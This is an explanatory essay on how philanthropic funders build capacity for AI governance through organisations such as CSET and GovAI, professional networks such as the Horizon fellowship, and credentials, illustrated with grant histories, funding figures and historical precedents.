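# Building institutions, professional networks and credentials for AI governance

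## What it means to build capacity in a field

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) affect society. People work on it in ministries, legislatures, universities, think tanks and AI companies, and private donors fund some of that work. A donor can fund a specific piece of work, such as a report on export controls for computer chips, or try to increase the field's ability to do useful work in the future. Funders call the second kind of spending capacity-building, or field-building when it supports a whole area of research or practice, for example through centres, fellowships, courses and journals.

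In December 2020 Luke Muehlhauser of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed five years of its grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He listed field-building as one of four priorities, with scholarships and career advice among the examples. In a footnote he added that much of the work aimed to build assets for the field other than individuals, "for example institutions, professional networks, credentialing methods, etc." He did not define these three terms or say how much money went to each.

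### Organisations, networks and credentials

Funders use "institution" to mean a lasting organisation with its own staff, budget and reputation. An institution can continue its work when people leave. A grant to one researcher ends when she takes another job, and her contacts and unfinished drafts go with her. A think tank can hire a successor, who inherits its data, colleagues and contacts, such as a committee clerk who already takes the think tank's calls. The drawback is that an organisation that has lost its purpose will keep seeking money because it still has staff to pay.

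A professional network consists of the working relationships through which people in a field find jobs, information and collaborators. Muehlhauser's review opens with a story that shows the value of such a network, although he told it only to show that governing a technology can matter a great deal. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the nuclear arsenal of the disintegrating Soviet Union. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for the dismantling of thousands of warheads. The effort needed both people who could write the report and someone with the connections to get them a meeting with the senators.

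A credential is any recognised sign that a person or body is competent. It may be as formal as a certificate or as informal as a fellowship whose name employers know. Among the formal kinds, certification is voluntary, a licence is legally required to practise, and accreditation is official recognition of a body that certifies or audits. All of them help people who cannot judge competence for themselves. A legislator hiring a first adviser on AI may be unable to tell an expert from someone who merely speaks well, and a grant that trains one person to be an expert does not solve that problem.

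One programme can supply all three assets. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains researchers in AI safety, began as a student side project. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS is now an organisation with a few dozen staff, and its alumni know one another across companies and government bodies. Its low admission rate has probably also made its name a credential, although it sets no examination.

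The 80% figure is hard to interpret because MATS supplied it, and because people who win a place at those odds might well have entered the field anyway. A funder would like to know the programme's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the spending, but an alumni survey cannot measure this.

### Four ways to spend the same money

Suppose a funder has $2 million for AI governance. The prices that follow are round numbers for illustration.

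Scholarships at $100,000 each would support twenty graduate students for a year. The students choose their own topics and, later, their own jobs. Some will leave for work unrelated to AI, and the funder may not know how many for five or ten years.

A funder can get an answer much faster by commissioning a paper. An established expert can deliver one in months, and the funder can read it and judge its quality. But the funder has to know which question to ask and which answer would help. Muehlhauser admitted that his team often did not know whether reaching a given policy goal would do good or harm, a difficulty he called sign uncertainty. Once the paper is published, only the text and whatever its author learned remain.

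With a placement fellowship, the $2 million pays for staff to select and train perhaps a dozen fellows, and for the fellows' salaries during temporary placements in a government office or think tank. It reaches fewer people than the scholarships, but the fellows get to know each other and their supervisors, next year's fellows can ask them for help, and each leaves with a credential that other employers may recognise. These benefits depend on the programme running again, which requires continued funding.

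A new think tank would spend the money on about ten staff and an office, might publish little in its first year, and would need the same sum again in its second. In return, the funder gets a group of people who can take up questions nobody foresaw when the grant was made.

The four grants also differ in who chooses the questions to study. A funder who commissions a paper chooses its question. In the other cases, students, selection committees or directors choose, and a director continues to do so for years. This is an advantage if the director knows more than the funder, but it also makes the funder's contribution harder to trace.

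### Who pays

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the change as part of a plan to serve more donors, in which the former programme areas became funds that other philanthropists can pay into. Good Ventures is still by far its largest source of money. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

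In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the AI spending had three aims: to show what the most advanced systems can do, to develop technical and policy safeguards (for example, by supporting think tanks), and to invest in a pipeline of people for government, civil society and academia. Two of these aims involve the kind of capacity Muehlhauser had in mind.

Funding for AI governance alone is hard to estimate. The closest figures are in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a category that does not mention governance and may exclude some of it. On governance specifically, Coefficient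 Giving's *Request for Proposals* says only that the funder expects its giving to keep growing in 2026.

The best overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that hosts public funding proposals. It has the same limitation, in that it covers AI safety as a whole and relies on estimates for many of its numbers. The table gives the bulletin's figures for nine of the thirteen funders it counts, as of 1 November 2026.

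| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Organisations and programmes, in grants of $12,000 to $160m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | AI resilience work; no grant list published yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Organisations, mostly through advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Organisations and individuals |
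| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly organisations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Open applications; no results published yet |
| BlueDot Impact | about $10,000 | $11m | Individuals and new projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Individuals and new organisations |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the thirteen funders' combined money in 2025 and about 54% of the money expected in 2026. The funding may be less spread out than it appears. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's figure includes causes other than AI. The donors also overlap. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026, and he also backs Lightcone Commons. The ranking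 could still change quickly, since Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Sums plainly meant for governance tend to be small compared with these totals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and one of its headings is "Growing the field". Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), backed by ten philanthropies with rather different priorities, also offers $10 million. Humanity AI wants students, workers and artists to set the agenda, whereas Coefficient looks mainly to specialists in catastrophic risk.

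### How the money divides between people and organisations

In 2020, Open Philanthropy published a list of 37 grants, the first from 2015, with a rough guess at the share of each that supported AI governance. It estimated the share at above 90% for 22 grants and between 35% and 90% for four. The other eleven, with shares below 35%, went to groups with wider interests, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute.

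Of the 22 grants that were almost wholly for governance, eleven are listed under the names of one or two researchers, nearly always with a university or think tank as host. For instance, the Center for a New American Security received money for Paul Scharre's work, and RAND for Andrew Lohn's. One grant is for scholarships. The other ten are listed under an organization or research group, including the World Economic Forum, the Wilson Center (three times) and Georgetown University's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. No listing mentions a certificate or an examination, so credentials seem to have been a goal that received little dedicated funding.

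The share of governance grants that name a researcher fell from six of eight up to 2019 to five of fourteen in 2020. In one case, support for a researcher, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, developed into support for an organisation. Open Philanthropy funded Yale for Dafoe in 2017, then Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for Dafoe in 2018, and in 2020 the same institute for GovAI, the research centre he had founded there. The counts reflect only how grants are labelled. The list gives no amounts, so a scholarship scheme counts the same as a whole think tank.

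Recent funding figures are plentiful, but neither Coefficient nor Manifund sorts them into people, networks, organisations and credentials. Coefficient's spending can be roughly divided by subject. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If those grants all fall within the wider totals of $168 million and $351 million, spending on security and field-building together rose from about $122 million to $194 million, while its share of the total fell from 73% to 55%.

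The other way to divide the funding is by grant size, on the assumption that a small grant usually goes to a person and a large one to an organisation. Coefficient's 232 recorded grants of 2025 average about $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 average $390,000, and the 144 projects funded through Manifund received an average of about $41,000. BlueDot, which began by running courses on AI safety, has made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging roughly $3,000, and 95 larger grants, averaging about $59,000, to people changing careers. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than seventeen times the total BlueDot had given away by November 2026.

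Individuals and organisations now get their money largely from different funders, and Coefficient has been moving towards funding organisations. In September 2026 it handed its career grants programme to BlueDot, with money to run it. In January it had closed its open call for AI governance proposals, which welcomed individuals as well as organisations and typically paid $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to the *Request for Proposals* listing on the Effective Altruism website. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice Coefficient published in May, explains that the team was putting more effort into spotting gaps, recruiting founders and helping to start new organisations because good applications to fill many of the gaps had not arrived. An unknown researcher with a plan now has one fewer place to apply, though others remain, including EA Funds' *Transformative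 AI Fund*, which typically gives individuals and new organisations $10,000 to $150,000.

People disagree about whether this is a good use of the money, not just about how large the grants should be. Some funders want above all to build organisations, because a lasting organisation can keep expertise ready until a government needs it. Others would put networks first, because officials make policy and they think the surest way to improve it is to get capable people into those officials' offices and keep them in touch with one another. Advocates of credentials want employers and regulators to have a dependable way to recognise competence. Some donors and campaigners would skip the infrastructure and pay good people and political campaigns directly while the rules for AI are still open. Some critics distrust all privately built capacity because they think a few rich donors should not shape the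 expertise a democracy relies on, however able the people they pay for.

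## The case for founding lasting organisations

Funders who want to build organisations start from their uncertainty about which policies would help. In 2020 Open Philanthropy could not tell whether tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely. Regulation might make developers more careful, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Open Philanthropy was also unsure about speeding up AI, which might ease political conflict through faster economic growth but leave less time to develop safeguards. A donor that cannot answer such questions has little reason to fund a campaign on either side. It can still fund people who will be able to judge when more is known, and an organisation that keeps them working together until then.

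### What the risk of harm does to a grant

A calculation by Open Philanthropy shows why sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm, matters so much to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected benefit is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Now suppose the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, which doubles the cost to $50,000 per unit even though success is still twice as likely as harm.

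Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would achieve nothing as long as a few succeeded on a large scale. This approach is much better suited to grants that might waste money than to grants that might do harm. The funder also wanted a minimum benefit per dollar, so doubling the price of a policy goal could rule it out.

An organisation could improve these odds by studying each policy first and dropping any it found harmful. The table adds two such cases, with invented probabilities, to Open Philanthropy's original pair.

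| Use of $1 million | No effect | 100 units of harm | 100 units of benefit | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back a policy that cannot backfire | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Back a policy that might backfire | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| Fund staff who spot half the harmful cases | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| Fund staff who spot every harmful case | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 | $25,000 |

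If the staff know no more than the funder, the expected value stays at 20 units and any benefit arrives later. If they spot half the harmful cases, it rises to 30. But the organisation must also still exist, and have officials' attention, when the decision comes. If the chance of that is below two in three, the expected value falls below 20 units, and the funder would do better to back the policy straight away. The table doesn't count the value of the same staff going on to work on other questions, which favours founding the organisation.

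### Why staff might know more later

GovAI's founder gives the fullest statement of the positive case in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). Dafoe considers the moment when a general, a diplomat or a chief executive makes an important decision about AI, and argues that research done years earlier is valuable if it leaves behind things that help that person decide well. These include a written answer to the right question, advisers who understand the subject, the standing that gets them a hearing, and a supply of trained younger researchers. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product.

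Dafoe illustrated this with the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. Yet nobody could have drafted a workable plan that early, because in 1945 and 1946 such a plan depended on relations with the Soviet Union, technical details of the bomb, and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed people with the technical ability of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. In Dafoe's telling, Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that expertise is necessary but that experts also need the trust of those with power.

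The 80% figure is one man's estimate, and he ran an organisation that stood to gain from it. Most of the assets he lists also belong to individuals, so a funder could build many of them with scholarships. An organisation adds a place where senior people can train junior ones, and gives both a reason to keep working on a subject before anyone in government asks about it.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) makes another argument for having researchers work in one organisation. It proposes a research centre modelled on RAND, the American institute that advised on nuclear strategy. Over roughly fifteen years, RAND and researchers close to it developed the concepts that governments needed for thinking about nuclear weapons, such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack). The paper argues that AI governance has no comparable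 vocabulary and no organisation dedicated to building one. The proposed centre would have about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year, or some $860,000 per scholar with all costs included. The scholars would study actors, incentives and institutions, so they would not need access to AI companies' models. A funder would struggle to develop a shared vocabulary by funding papers one at a time, because researchers have to adopt and correct one another's terms.

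There is some evidence that people did learn more by waiting. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since his earlier review, and he listed policies he now tentatively favoured, including tracking advanced chips, licensing the development of the most capable models, testing by independent auditors, and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do harm. The uncertainty had narrowed, but it still remained when Nick Marsh wrote *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Marsh found that some proposals that look excellent at first fail when their effects are traced through plausible scenarios, and apart from two recommendations, he thought near-term AI policy was confusing.

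### The organisation inherits the uncertainty

A think tank will eventually make recommendations, and some may do harm. When the White House's science office asked for comments on national AI policy, GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)* recommended more money to enforce export controls on chips, mandatory reports of large training runs, and identity checks on the biggest buyers of computing power. These are reasonable ideas, but they are also the kind of intermediate goal that Open Philanthropy had struggled to classify as helpful or harmful, so funding GovAI meant accepting whatever risks its advice carried.

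The case for capacity therefore assumes that future staff will know more than the funder does now and will want roughly what the funder wants. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, makes the second assumption explicit in *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, where he describes capacity-building as increasing the influence of future agents "with our values". He doubts that the strategy escapes the problem of unawareness. Building capacity lets people act on considerations that nobody has noticed yet, but DiGiovanni replied in an online exchange that this doesn't help if the strategy's unintended effects might outweigh its intended ones.

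Taken to its limit, his objection counts against almost any action, since every grant has side effects that nobody can foresee. The objection is stronger when someone can name the side effect. For example, a new think tank draws attention to its subject before its staff have advised anyone, and that attention may lead to bad laws. Open Philanthropy raised this worry about the largest organisation it founded in this field.

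### The report behind the Nunn-Lugar Act

Open Philanthropy's favourite precedent is the Nunn-Lugar Act, which followed a report by Ash Carter and his colleagues. In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of fissile material and more than a million citizens working at nuclear facilities, many of them facing financial ruin. Nunn recalled that Carter's report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar won over their fellow senators within three to four weeks. Open Philanthropy noted that by 2013 the programme had eliminated over 7,616 warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites.

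The story is a weaker argument for founding organisations than it looks. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a temporary task force and a report on a known danger, which is close to commissioning a paper. Lasting organisations helped indirectly, since Carter's study came out of Harvard, where the necessary knowledge existed before the crisis. It is also unclear how much the report changed. By Carter's own account, written with William Perry, Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so Congress might have passed something like the act anyway, perhaps later or in a worse form.

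There was also little doubt that unguarded warheads were a bad thing. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser said in a footnote that he was not claiming that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI was urgent.

### CSET and the departure of its founder

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant with much the same reasoning as above. The funder expected demands for government action on AI to grow, could not foresee the details on which good policy would depend, and wanted officials to have good advice when the time came. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing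 to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race.

CSET's main goals were to assess technology in the countries that American policymakers watch, write papers and briefings with practical options, and prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy admired his experience in government and his attention to the risks of new technology. It also believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money, so choosing him was a way to align CSET's aims with its own.

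The funder acknowledged several risks. Nobody understood advanced AI well, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might cause premature and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and the funder wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and whether it still agreed with the centre's plans.

Matheny left CSET in March 2021, a little over two years into the five-year grant. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that he would hold senior technology posts on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. CSET announced the appointments on 8 March. That January, Good Ventures had recorded a further $8 million for CSET in a notice that named him as its leader.

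The funder responded that summer with another $38.92 million over three years, described in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The grant was meant to add to the earlier support and came to about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the original grant. Good Ventures did not mention Matheny's departure or any reconsideration in the notice. Open Philanthropy may have reviewed CSET thoroughly and liked what it found, but it gave no explanation to readers who remembered the condition of 2019.

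The three grants come to $101.9 million. CSET put the August increase slightly higher, at $42 million, and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports under its new director, Dewey Murdick. CSET had been built around Matheny, but it continued to do well after he left. However, Murdick had been on the founding team Matheny assembled, as had Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who became interim executive director in September 2025. These handovers were therefore easier than one to an outsider would be.

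Matheny's move obliged the funder to reconsider its grant, but it also achieved part of what the grant was for, since one of CSET's goals was to prepare people for government. A funder of any organisation that trains people for public office has to expect the organisation's best staff to leave.

### What CSET has produced

CSET has remained productive since then. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records over 80 pieces of analysis, dozens of translations and hundreds of briefings for officials and industry leaders in 2024. Its staff also launched AGORA, a public archive of laws, regulations and standards on AI. In 2025, CSET researchers testified before House and Senate committees and examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards related to AI to see how commercial firms and the People's Liberation Army work together. Projects like the contract study need people who can read Chinese,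 handle large datasets and understand military procurement, so a scholarship holder working alone would find them hard to carry out.

CSET reports that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence have all cited its research, and that its former staff went to the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford. This is a respectable record, but the citations show only that officials read the research, not that it changed their decisions.

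CSET's clearest link to a policy is through its people. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, after joining the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The newspaper treats these connections as a possible conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

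The episode helps the case for founding organisations because it suggests that, within two or three years of opening, a think tank can place people where decisions are made. It is also awkward for that case, because the decision concerned keeping an advantage over China, and Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder, had warned in 2019 against the single-minded pursuit of such advantages. CSET had gained the influence its funder hoped for, but whether the result was good or bad was still in dispute, since one can defend the controls as a way of slowing a race or attack them as a way of intensifying it.

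### GovAI's slower growth

GovAI has taken almost the opposite route. It began at Yale in 2016, moved to Oxford, and is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary. Some of Open Philanthropy's later grants to it have been small. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* describes a grant of $441,613, less than 1% of CSET's founding grant, to fund research and bring new people into the field.

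On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office in Washington. It hopes to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years. It trained 13 fellows in Washington in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, in full-time, three-month programmes. It also runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three cohorts have finished and a fourth is due to finish in December.

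The gradual approach let funders see years of work before committing large sums, and GovAI has survived moving between two universities and then becoming independent. But it also delayed GovAI's presence in Washington. GovAI had commented on American policy since 2022, and some alumni had taken jobs in think tanks there, yet it had no permanent staff in the city until the past year. It describes the next few years as critical for American AI policy and is hiring for them now. Dafoe argued for having experts ready before the decisive moment, and readiness includes being close enough for officials to call. CSET had experts in Washington from the start because its funder paid for them in advance.

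### Drift, and knowing when to stop

An organisation that outlasts its founder may also drift from the founder's purpose. In an extreme case, Open Philanthropy gave a grant in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, partly to support AI governance. OpenAI is now one of the companies that people in the field most want to govern.

CSET has changed far less, but a sceptic could still find signs of drift. Its first spring symposium, in 2025, was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, and its governance team testified to Congress on protecting American advantages over China. These look like the preoccupations that Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would temper. But following foreign technology was one of CSET's goals from the beginning, and security officials are unlikely to listen to a think tank that ignores their questions. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner also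 described a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, and said that CSET would expand its work on the most advanced models. That is much closer to the funder's original concerns. Outsiders can't tell from public events what CSET's experts advise in private, so drift remains unproven.

CSET's research subjects are likely to shift somewhat because of how it chooses them. Under its *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes from questions that policymakers and other leaders send in and from what the staff think decision-makers need. The policy stresses independence, which gives officials a reason to trust the results, but also means that a donor who dislikes the direction of the work can do little except stop giving.

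CSET's donor lists suggest that its largest backer, Open Philanthropy, may have stopped or at least paused its funding. The 2024 report lists Open Philanthropy among donors of $10 million or more, and the Hewlett Foundation among those giving between $1 million and $10 million. These figures probably combine gifts from several years, because the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* notice records a grant of only $275,000 for twelve months in October 2024. The 2025 list covers only gifts made that year, and it includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. Its largest donors are Craig Falls and Google.org, at $1 million or more each, followed by Eric Schmidt and three foundations in the band below. Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums. The minimums of all the 2025 donors' bands add up to only about $2.4 million, although the true total could be much higher, and CSET may still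 have been spending earlier grants.

The change of donors can be read as a success, because CSET now attracts money from people who didn't help found it and have no earlier investment to protect. It also shows why organisations can outlive their usefulness. If the original funder decides the work is no longer worth funding, the staff can look for others who want something slightly different. CSET has set up an advisory board and completed a strategic review, and it offers a membership programme to companies and foundations. These steps don't show whether CSET is healthy or mainly trying to survive, because a think tank in either position would take them.

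Fixed-term grants offer some protection because they give the funder regular occasions to ask whether an organisation is still useful. Open Philanthropy's main grants to CSET, for example, lasted five years and three years. These grants work better if the funder says in advance what would count as failure and later publishes its assessment. In 2019 Open Philanthropy did unusually well at saying what would count as failure, but in August 2021 it could have added a paragraph on why CSET still deserved its money without Matheny.

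## The case for professional networks and placement in government

The think tank CSET lost its founder when Jason Matheny left for the White House. Donors who prioritize professional networks might consider his move the best result of the grant. These donors think officials learn about AI mostly from the people they hire or call, so they would rather fund those contacts than another report.

### What a network does

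Suppose a Senate committee wants to hire someone who understands AI chips. It advertises the job and 200 people apply. At fifteen minutes per application, a staff member needs 50 hours to read them all, and if she doesn't know the subject, she may still not be able to tell which applicants do. If she calls a former colleague who works on chips, she could have the names of three good candidates by the afternoon.

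This saving matters most when employers and candidates have little in common. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot recalled that while helping to recruit CSET's staff in 2019, he met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere to learn about policy but found few suitable programmes, so he started one, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

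People also hear about job openings and policy decisions earlier through their networks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter *Launchpad* advises interns in Washington to start networking with the people in their own office, because the legislative director might know that an allied office is about to have a vacancy. Similarly, someone with friends on a committee's staff can find out who is drafting a bill and what they are stuck on while there is still time to help, whereas an equally able researcher without those friends may not see the bill until it is published.

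A network also makes recommendations more reliable. The Horizon Institute for Public Service newsletter tells interns that a strong reference from someone who has watched them work can help them a lot, and that employers often see the lack of one as a warning. Employers can trust a reference more when they expect to deal with the referee again, because a referee who oversells a weak candidate will find it harder to place the next candidate.

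The number of possible connections in a network grows faster than its membership. A network of 100 people contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. Adding 35 people raises the number of pairs by 83%, to 9,045. Most of those pairs will never speak, and a few sociable members probably make most of the introductions, so the practical benefit grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Still, this is some reason for a funder to enlarge an existing network before starting another.

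Some of what members gain is lost by people outside the network. When a member gets a job because she heard of the vacancy a week early, the office benefits only if she is better than the person it would otherwise have hired. People also tend to recommend others like themselves, so members of a close network can overlook able outsiders and share the same mistakes.

### The Federalist Society

The precedent funders know best is the Federalist Society. Conservative law students who felt out of place in mostly liberal American law schools founded it in the early 1980s. The political scientist Steven Teles wrote its history in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser (2017) quoted the book at length in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* and thought it might be the most impressive of more than 50 histories he had read or skimmed.

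Teles identified four functions of the Society. First, it recruited students and practising lawyers who sympathised with the movement. Second, it trained them. Frequent debates taught them conservative legal ideas and made them more confident in arguing for those ideas, and running the Society's student and lawyer groups gave them leadership experience. Third, it made conservative ideas more respectable in law schools and other institutions that confer professional standing. Fourth, and perhaps most important in Teles's view, it created social ties. Without the Society, people starting new projects would have had to find allies one at a time, and some projects would not have been worth the trouble.

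These ties were by-products of the Society's meetings. Teles argued that lawyers and students attended mainly because they found the ideas stimulating, and that the meetings produced useful contacts because they did not aim to. He thought the same of the economics seminars that the law professor Henry Manne ran for judges and other professors. This is plausible, because a good debate attracts people who care about the subject, and they are more worth knowing than people who come to an event advertised as a chance to make contacts.

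Confirmation Tales, a sympathetic newsletter, attributes much of the Society's success to its restraint. The Society does not lobby, take positions on policy, endorse nominees or submit briefs to courts, which probably helped it keep members who disagreed with one another. Members were still free to act on their own. *It's the Network* (2013) traces their work as litigators, academics, judges and writers of outside briefs in 12 Supreme Court cases decided between 1983 and 2001, and finds that they got ideas into the Court's opinions. Teles adds that the movement's networks helped to identify sympathetic candidates for judgeships and government jobs. An organisation that stays neutral on policy can therefore still have a network that pushes policy in one direction.

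In a 2009 review of Teles's book for Crooked Timber, the sociologist Fabio Rojas concluded that winning elections was not enough for conservatives, who also needed networks and organisations to carry out their policies. The conservative lawyers argued for decades about legal theory, but they broadly agreed on which way they wanted to move the law. AI specialists disagree about whether the government should speed the technology up, slow it down or leave it alone. A network of them can raise the level of knowledge in government, but a funder has much less idea which policies will result. Teles also warned against copying the Federalist Society, because its founders had designed it to fix particular weaknesses of the conservative movement.

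### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon builds its network more directly, by finding people jobs. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. Horizon then became an independent non-profit and spent $2.66 million in its first year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Chronicle also lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's supporters.

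Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprints the call for the class of 2027. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions, and selection also includes interviews, reference checks and a short paid test of the kind of work fellows do. Applicants need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology, but they do not need policy experience. They apply for one of three tracks (the executive branch, Congress or think tanks) at one of three levels. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and can go only to think tanks. Fellows have at least three years or a doctorate, and senior fellows, a new level, have twelve years or more.

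Training runs from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo for an official. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who already work on technology policy. For most fellows, these are presumably their first useful contacts in the network.

Matching follows in April and May. Fellows choose which offices or think tanks to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Each host decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Zwetsloot said someone had compared the process to a dating app, because many people on both sides wanted to meet but had no way of finding each other.

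The placement usually begins in the summer. It lasts six months for junior fellows and twelve for fellows and senior fellows, who may be able to renew for a second term. Horizon pays base salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The host supervises and directs all the work.

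In 2023 most Horizon fellows received $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot explained at the time that Horizon did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The $105,000 rate has since risen by about 24%. Unless government salaries have kept pace, the fellowship's pay now does less to screen out people who will leave for industry.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in the administration or in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The House and the Senate have their own ethics rules on fellows with outside funding. Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher who worked on AI policy under President Biden, took leave from his Georgetown professorship to serve under the same act. He told the Washington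 Examiner that Congress had passed it to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

Some press critics see a conflict of interest in such arrangements. Horizon takes no positions on policy, and its rules bar it from taking money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular decisions. It also says it does not select fellows for their views. These rules resemble the Federalist Society's, but Horizon's network begins with jobs. People apply because they want a career in government, so the contacts are part of what Horizon promises them. Fellows who train together and then work in neighbouring offices may well form strong ties, but once their careers are secure they will have fewer reasons to keep meeting than lawyers who enjoy the same debates.

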